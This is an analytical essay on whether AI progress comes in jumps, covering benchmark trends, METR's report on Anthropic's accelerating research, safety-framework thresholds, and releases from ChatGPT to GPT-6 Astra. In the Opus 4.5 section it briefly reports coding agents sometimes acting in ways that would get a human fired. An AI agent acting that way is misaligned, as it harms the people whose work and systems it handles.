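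Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026 with four measures: its index, METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Its researchers tried eight types of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to only the earlier data, compared its predictions with the next six months of data, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This guards against the common mistake of trusting a flexible curve because it fits past data very well, when it can still predict badly.

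On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so Epoch AI found both a step and a change in slope. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and the researchers could not determine a growth rate. They also checked that the result did not come from companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster when each new record counts as a data point.

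WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each problem and no outside tools, a situation that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. They are good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but they don't show that models began to improve faster at everything.

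A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its component trends does. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose toward tenfold, without either company's growth rate having to rise. Similarly, the trend for the world's best model could accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

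A steeper slope may not last, either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly suggests that Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have scored high because it was unusually large for its date. If so, later models may return to a slower pace.

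### METR's report on Anthropic

In a report of November 5, 2026, METR claims that the slope of the trend at Anthropic has changed again. The report's headline number, growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR's overall judgment, in passages that Zvi quotes, is less precise. It says that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

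By AI Impacts' measure, Anthropic is 0.9 years ahead of its trend after making 1.9 years of progress in one year. At a constant 1.9 times the old rate, it would need about 11 years to get ten years ahead. A company could double its pace for a decade without producing a discontinuity, so a measure designed for sudden steps is poorly suited to a sustained speedup like this.

METR's team held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Although they attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, they thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told them that AI mainly assisted researchers and did not yet do research on its own.

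METR itself considered some of the evidence weak. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR had doubts about that estimate too.

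Whether the index shows a step or a slope depends on which models one includes. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models keep rising after that step, which is hard to explain without a steeper slope. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. The company's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's rose to 1.9 because it included newer models. So much of the difference comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

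METR's caveat about a slow baseline could also matter a great deal. Suppose the company's index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, but if 14 points a year would have been normal, it is only 1.36 times the normal rate.

Readers can't settle these questions because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

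Critics also question METR's independence, because it can do such work only if companies give it access. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw from the work. It takes no payment from AI companies, and no employee held Anthropic shares at the time. None of this shows that the result is wrong. In one respect, METR's assessment was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR, which had also read a private version of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown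 calls, research group says*.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller speedup. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's own estimate for the whole field, which is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while this one compares OpenAI with the field. But if AI assistance alone could double a company's pace, one would expect a larger effect at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily.

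In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to all of these measures. He argues that computer-graded tests favor clear-cut tasks and that company data on messier work show much slower progress. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so his objection applies mainly to forecasters who extend that conclusion to research in general. The evidence makes a recent slope change at Anthropic likely, but its size and cause are still uncertain, and one company's pace is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

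### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers use a different kind of threshold in their safety frameworks, the policies that commit them to certain precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. Most of these thresholds are defined by what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. How quickly earlier models approached that level doesn't affect whether a model meets it.

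A model can therefore cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. In 2025 OpenAI raised its risk ratings in three areas, while progress on several benchmarks was close to what forecasters had predicted. Steady progress eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Conversely, a model could leap ahead in mathematics without gaining any ability that a framework lists.

AI research is an exception because the danger is partly the pace itself. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress in one year, measured in effective compute and based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The test in OpenAI's framework was whether AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Both need a baseline, so they have the same problems as any trend line. After METR's report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic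 appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but METR's figure used a different measure and a later baseline than the 2025 definition.

Asking only whether AI can do research by itself could miss such a change, because a model that cannot replace any team may still make all of them faster. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model could not do research and development in key areas. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, and it recommended better staff surveys and indicators that give earlier warning.

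### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of a jump gives the old and new models the same tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But employees chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have learned what the agents were good at. OpenAI itself warns about this, as iXBT notes. METR deliberately changed its tasks in version 1.1, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. It then had to retest older models, because comparing new scores on the new tasks with old scores on the old tasks would have mixed changes in the models with changes in the test.

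Elicitation should match as well, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Testers can give each model the same amount of tuning and report the result from its best setup, rather than use a prompt that suits only one model.

Testers can easily overlook that spending more on computing power raises the scores of many existing models. Suppose an old model scores 40% when the tester spends $1 per task and 60% at $100. A new model that also scores 60% at $100 has not improved, but it appears 20 points better when compared with the old model's $1 result. Testers can avoid this mistake by plotting each model's success against spending and comparing the whole curves. METR has surveyed ways of comparing agents whose performance changes with spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of them, the "expenditure horizon", which concerns the point at which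 an agent becomes more expensive than a person.

The models also need to be dated consistently. Companies may use a model internally for months before they release it, so dating old models by release and new ones by the end of training will show an acceleration that did not happen.

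## Five releases tested as capability jumps

Since 2022, people have described at least five releases as jumps: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. They stood out for different reasons, which makes them a good test of the definitions. It helps to know how far each one performed above the trend, on how many kinds of task, with what prompts and tools, and whether it let people do something new.

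### ChatGPT and the model behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reports that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5", free to the public, within two weeks. This confused some of them, because the company had spent the year working toward GPT-4. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

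ChatGPT's popularity surprised even the company that built it, though the staff knew the model well. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists involved, said, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which it had finished in early 2022, according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). VentureBeat reported at the time that other models in the series, such as davinci-002 and davinci-003, were for developers. In a transcript published by CEO Interviews, Andrew Mayne recalls a meeting about the launch. He says GPT-3.5 had been out for months and, judging by the test scores, ChatGPT was "the same thing". The new part, as he remembers it, was the interface, which meant users didn't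 have to prompt as much.

Mayne's account probably gives too little credit to the chat training. OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked the model's replies much as they had for InstructGPT. The launch post illustrates one effect with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI chose that example itself, but on the trick questions that Hagendorff and colleagues used, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 also caught the false assumptions far more often than the closely related GPT-3-davinci-003.

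The interface made corrections easy. In another example from the launch post, a programmer pastes in faulty code, ChatGPT asks for more context, and the programmer explains that the error never surfaces. A developer could have set up a similar exchange with an earlier model, but most people would not have known how.

Free access explains how a million people could try ChatGPT in five days, but not why any of them came back. The Verge (2024) has some evidence from the small group who tested it before launch. Fedus recalled that about 10% of them used it every day, and a colleague remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. A few people clearly found it very useful before it was famous.

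Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, because the public got the chat training, the chat window and free access all at once. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to offer some people a free GPT-3.5 without the chat training and others a paid version with it. The closest comparison is davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback and launched at about the same time. It had no free chat window, and its audience was much smaller than ChatGPT's.

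Trend lines are little help in judging ChatGPT, because Epoch AI has extended its index back to December 2021 but warns that the values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. OpenAI already had a better model, GPT-4, when it released ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT was a jump, it was in what the public could use.

### GPT-4 as a broad gain

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it changed the model but kept the chat window, which makes the comparison cleaner. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles and on the simulated bar exam, and it beat the forecasts on MMLU. These tests have little in common, so training for one narrow skill can't easily explain the gains.

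The setup explains some of GPT-4's results, such as its best score on MATH, which it achieved using a tool that ran programs. But GPT-4 kept most of its lead on the puzzles even when it had to answer immediately.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at just over three months. Since February 2024 the leader has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

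How long a model stays ahead depends on how fast its rivals improve as well as on how good it is. If GPT-4's rivals improved by 8 points a year, roughly the rate before April 2024, and took a year to catch up, then GPT-4 began about 8 points ahead, or one year of progress. If they improved more slowly, its initial lead was smaller. A later model may have been a large improvement even if its record lasted only seven weeks, because the field has since improved almost twice as fast.

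METR's time horizons give a second estimate. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, the horizon doubled eight times between GPT-4's release and the spring of 2026, when it reached about 17 hours. Halving 17 hours eight times gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, so GPT-4's was three doublings longer:

3 × 196 days ≈ 19 months

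The 196 days are METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so it was about 16 months ahead of the trend.

But the choice of dates can mislead in this comparison. OpenAI had finished GPT-3.5 early in 2022, and by mid-November it had a version of GPT-4 that Roose describes as stunningly good. If about nine months separated the two models inside the company, the same gain was about 10 months ahead of the trend. The public saw two advances in one winter partly because OpenAI had held the older model back from general use for most of a year. The very short horizons are also uncertain, because a few easy tasks can double a model's result. Even so, both ways of dating the models put GPT-4 roughly a year ahead.

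There is less evidence that GPT-4 let people do new kinds of work. One Useful Thing credits it with making ChatGPT the default AI for many people. With a four-minute horizon, GPT-4 could draft a letter or write a short function much better than its predecessor, but it was not suited to work that would take a person an afternoon.

### What programmers noticed after Claude Opus 4.5

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, said of AI agents that "they just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and try again without a person approving each step. By December the proportions had reversed. In February 2026 he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before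 December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. Other programmers noticed a change at around the same time, including several who had been sceptics:

- Lawson (2026), in *AI tribalism*, had thought of language models a year earlier as amusing toys. Now Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of his code.
- Max Woolf, another former sceptic quoted by Willison, kept giving the new models tasks that would have taken him months. He wrote that they kept doing them correctly.
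- Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, cleaned up a data set for a friend. He would once have charged $350,000 for the job. He also warned that the websites and apps the agent built could be flawed.
- Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* comes from a programmer who had stopped coding in early 2023. He could now build software without looking at the code, and his impression was that nobody could do this before Opus 4.5.

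The scores from the same weeks look ordinary. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, Anthropic's previous model scored 77.2%, and OpenAI took the record in mid-November with 77.9%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, below what forecasters had expected. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August and the best model in December scored about 154. The trend of 15 points a year would have added nearly 6 points, so Opus 4.5 can't have been far above the trend. Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's time horizon at 50% success but not at 80%.

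How could so small a gain change so much? Willison's explanation, from January 2026, is that models sometimes improve a little and tip "across an invisible capability line". Some simple arithmetic shows how such a line could arise. Suppose a programmer needs T minutes to do a task by hand and c minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the programmer has to do the task after all. Delegating saves time on average if

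c + (1 − p)T < T, which means p > c / T

If a task takes an hour and the instructions and checking take half an hour, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save any. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time wastes an average of three minutes per task, while one that succeeds 55% of the time saves three minutes, so a sensible programmer would start using it. If the programmer can check the work quickly, even a 50% success rate can be useful. Willison had OpenAI's agent translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in 4.5 hours, and such parsers have a large public set of tests that will catch many mistakes without anyone reading the code.

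The threshold alone can't explain the reaction, though. Saving three minutes per task is hardly enough to make someone rethink their career, and programmers with different tasks should have reached the threshold in different months. A large group probably noticed at once because the improvement on long tasks was bigger than the benchmarks showed, because news spread and persuaded people to try again, or both.

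The model's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the software around it. Lawson wrote that he had no idea whether to credit Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the clever design of Claude Code. He used a second program to look for bugs and gave its findings to Claude, which lowers c as well as raising p. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) credits Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code. Addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, also credits better specifications and working habits, and suspects that Karpathy's proportions apply more to new or personal projects than to old code.

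Two observations suggest that the improvement came from the models. Ford had already found Claude Code helpful before November, when it "suddenly got much better". Woolf and Willison had similar success with OpenAI's agent, so one company's interface can't explain the improvement.

The witnesses are less reliable about dates. Karpathy dated the change to December, and most others dated it to November. Fowler and Willison both wrote that GPT-5.2 came out in November, but it was released in December. People who noticed no change also had little reason to write about it, and the creator of Claude Code, whom addyo quotes as saying that it now wrote practically all his team's code, had a product to sell. Heavy users still saw awful mistakes. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, had used AI heavily since November and responded by starting a thousand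 more agents when he found that they sometimes did things that would get a human fired on the spot.

These statements are good evidence that experienced programmers began to delegate work they had previously done themselves. Determining whether they produced more or better software as a result requires productivity studies.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step exercise

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step network exercise. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said the model's score on the Epoch index was close to the trend.

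Both can be right. To finish the exercise, a model has to get through every step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely are not, the chance of finishing would be s³², where s is the chance of getting through any one step:

| Chance of success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A model that improves from 90% to 95% success per step has made a moderate gain, but it finishes about six times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect for exact-match scoring. Mythos Preview being the first to finish is therefore evidence that it passed a threshold, but much weaker evidence of how far it was ahead of the model before it. The threshold still matters, because a defender cares whether an attack is completed.

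METR's figures show a solid but not extraordinary gain. Mythos Preview slightly more than doubled the longest time horizon at 80% success. That equals roughly three to six and a half months of progress, depending on the starting year of the trend, before subtracting the progress one would expect between two releases anyway. (The trend comes from the 50% horizon, so the comparison is approximate.)

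People who disagree about Mythos may also be looking at different indexes. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's method, on which the public models seem to show a step at Mythos. Hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly. Mythos could show a step on Anthropic's index and a normal gain on Epoch AI's, particularly if the internal tests concentrate on what Anthropic trains its models to do.

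The best evidence that Mythos Preview let people do something new is a rise in disclosed software vulnerabilities rather than a benchmark result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the model's release. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix such flaws. The increase followed the release and is too large to be ordinary variation, but the figures don't show which tool found each flaw. Other models were also improving, and companies choose when to publish. The count is still stronger evidence than a programmer's impression, because it records actual flaws that many organizations found and reported.

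### GPT-6 Astra and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a solution. People can solve all the games. The leading model in July, Claude Opus 5, had scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

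The difference lies in what the model can remember. In the Standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write down. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried both at several levels of reasoning effort:

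| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affects results with the adapter, but it has a large effect in the Standard setup. More effort doesn't always help there, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. A tester who had tried only the low setting would have put Astra behind the July leader. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per run compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard setup.

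News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard setup, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar improvement for Sol from retaining its reasoning and compressing long conversations. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

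In the Standard setup, Sol scored 7.8%, Opus 5 30.2% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, Sol would score about 23% if its 7.8% tripled, compared with Astra's 99.9%. That estimate is rough because OpenAI may have run its July test on different games. Either way, Astra was far ahead of both earlier models, so mixing the setups affects the size of the jump on this benchmark but not whether there was one.

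It is harder to say how far above trend this was, because the benchmark dates from March 2026 and has little trend to compare against. Before launch, ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even when AI solved the games, it would need many more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles. In a comment that OpenAI published with the release, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

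Measures that cover more kinds of task don't show such a step. Epoch AI's index rose only a little. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above Sol on its general index, which tied it with the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but didn't raise the top score. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports what seems to be an earlier result from the same firm, in which Astra performed about as well as Sol overall and improved significantly only as a coding agent. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1, and buyers may care more about that than about a few points.

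ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Solving such games isn't anyone's job, and there is little independent evidence so far that Astra lets users do anything they couldn't do with the summer's models.

Competitors also caught up quickly on the general index. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, against 53 for Astra. Moonshot plans to let anyone download Kimi. OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which now lists the older model at 57. The older model's score presumably changed because the firm revised its index or its tests, and the four-point difference is as large as some of the gains that people call jumps.

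### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies four definitions of a capability jump to the five releases. A leap on a particular test counts only if the models had the same setup.

| Release | Ten years of progress at once | At least six months ahead on a broad measure | Leap on a particular test | Let people do something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | Unlikely, but the early data are poor | Yes, on trick questions | Yes, for the general public |
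| GPT-4 | No | Yes, about a year | Yes, on many tests | Partly: mostly the same uses, done better |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No | No | Yes, according to many programmers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Disputed | Yes, on the 32-step exercise | Probably, in finding software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | Yes, on ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet clear |

None of the five releases comes near ten years of progress, so that definition can't distinguish between them. GPT-4 is the only one that clearly passes the test on a broad measure, because it improved on almost everything at once. Any measure that combines many tests dilutes a gain confined to one area. In a plain average of 37 benchmarks, Astra's 32-point gain over Opus 5 on one of them would add less than a point. Epoch AI's index is not a plain average, but it also dilutes narrow gains.

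Opus 4.5 meets the definition based on use but neither of the two based on scores. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meets both score-based definitions but not the one based on use. A benchmark gives equal credit for every problem solved, whereas a user gets very little from an agent until its work is worth checking, and then a great deal. Nobody designs a benchmark so that scores rise fastest at the exact point where users change their minds. The definitions can also disagree because people can only use what a company makes available, so a change in access, as with ChatGPT, can look like a change in ability.

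Some definitions depend instead on what rivals release. FutureSearch analyzes a forecasting question about when OpenAI will release a "step change" model, which has to hold a majority lead for at least four weeks. It notes that a lull in other companies' releases over the holidays could help a model meet that requirement. A model with the same abilities could therefore qualify in December but not in March.

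Definitions based on what users notice have a different weakness, which is that users keep noticing new jumps. In November 2026, Willison published a post titled *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. If programmers feel a jump every four months, each may be real to them, but a forecaster would do better to treat the jumps together as a fast trend.

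## What a practical advance is and how it is shown

Many programmers began handing work to AI agents in late 2025 because the agents seemed to have become good enough. Such impressions can be wrong. In a trial earlier that year, experienced developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down.

A new model is a practical advance if it changes the outcome of real work. Four conditions have to hold:

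- The model succeeds often enough for the job in question.
- It saves more than it costs, including the time people spend writing instructions, checking the output and repairing mistakes.
- It copes with tasks as they come up at work, where information is missing, goals are vague and other people are involved.
- Something that people wanted gets measurably better, such as the time it takes to fix a bug. A rise in something that is merely easy to count, such as lines of code, is not enough.

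### How checking can cancel out a fast draft

Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a small feature by hand, and a model can draft it in 5. The programmer then spends 20 minutes checking the draft. In 40% of cases the check reveals a fault, which takes 50 minutes to repair because the programmer first has to understand unfamiliar code. In another 5% of cases a mistake gets past the check and costs five hours later on. The average time per feature is

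5 + 20 + (0.40 × 50) + (0.05 × 300) = 60 minutes

The programmer gets a draft twelve times as fast but saves no time overall. A model that produced the same drafts instantly would save only five minutes, while one that made half as many mistakes of both kinds would cut the average time to 42.5 minutes. If the programmer skipped the check and each faulty draft, 45% of the total, added five hours, the average would rise to 140 minutes.

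These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents named output that is "almost right but not quite" as a top frustration (Dubach, *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*). A nearly correct answer can take up more time than an obvious failure, which a programmer can throw away at once.

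A longer time horizon does not measure how much time a user saves. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that one would also have to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. Finding this out takes detailed records, such as screen recordings.

The cost of computing also matters. The median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used about $23,000 or more. Researchers seem to think the agents are worth the cost. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. But these are employees' opinions of their own company's product,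 and nobody had to give anything up.

### Why 50% success is a weak standard

METR's best-known time horizons are for 50% success. Few people would let an assistant pay invoices at that rate. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* shows how much a stricter standard matters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. On METR's fitted curve, the model's odds of success were roughly inversely proportional to the length of the task, so for a required success rate p,

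longest suitable task ≈ 60 minutes × (1 − p) / p

| Success rate required | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | About 3 minutes |
| 99% | About 36 seconds |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond what METR could measure reliably. Even so, Epoch AI notes that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more.

The drop was steeper for Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon on METR's older task set fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, a nearly elevenfold difference. On METR's newer task set (METR, 2026), the model's 50% estimate was 11% higher, at about 5 hours 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The interval is so wide partly because the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses. Claude Mythos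 Preview's horizon fell from a very uncertain 17 hours at 50% to 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

However, models may meet a stricter standard for an ability soon after they meet a looser one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours at 50% success in August 2025. Eight months later, Mythos Preview handled tasks of about that length with 80% success.

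Nobody knows how long the wait is for 99% success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolation is not a good substitute, since extending the line through Opus 4.5's two original figures gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. The 80% figures are not fully independent measurements. METR fits one simple curve to all of a model's results, so a model that gets better at the longest tasks can have a shorter horizon at 80%. That may explain some of the gap for Opus 4.5.

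A model with a 50% average success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can rely on it for the first group if they learn to recognize those tasks, but otherwise they have to check everything.

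The fair comparison for a machine expected to succeed 99% of the time is with people doing their own jobs, which METR did not measure. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they attempted, but Epoch AI says many testers lacked the right expertise, got bored or gave up early because of how METR paid them.

### Real tasks have loose ends

Email is an example of a task that seems easy for models but is hard to hand over to them. Models write polite, clear emails much faster than people do, but when a writer for Epoch AI looked through the messages he had received, he found that a model could not have written most of them without knowing things like the sender's schedule, what two people had said in a meeting, or whether someone wanted a job. Giving a model access to a calendar is simple, but recording everyone's conversations so that it can follow up on them would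 raise privacy problems unrelated to how well it writes.

Lee points out that at work, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Benchmark designers leave such complications out on purpose, because a fair test needs clear instructions and an answer that software can check. METR did not claim that its test covered them. When it introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it considered the connection with real-world impact unclear and noted that agents could not reliably do even fairly simple office work, such as that of a remote assistant.

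The subject tested matters just as much. Epoch AI cites a calculation that computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if they had been tested on chess, but this would not have shown that they could do a day's office work.

Messiness in a task lowers models' performance more than people's. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, reports that models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. If that holds, messiness delays practical advances but doesn't prevent them.

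Some newer results suggest that judgment is a harder problem. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train for than coding, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

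### Trials with software developers

An early trial found a large speedup from AI assistance, but only on one small, self-contained exercise. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested code using an early OpenAI model, were 56% faster. But the model had probably seen many similar programs in its training data.

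*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, used real work instead. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. Because they listed the tasks beforehand, producing more code or splitting one job into several could not inflate the results.

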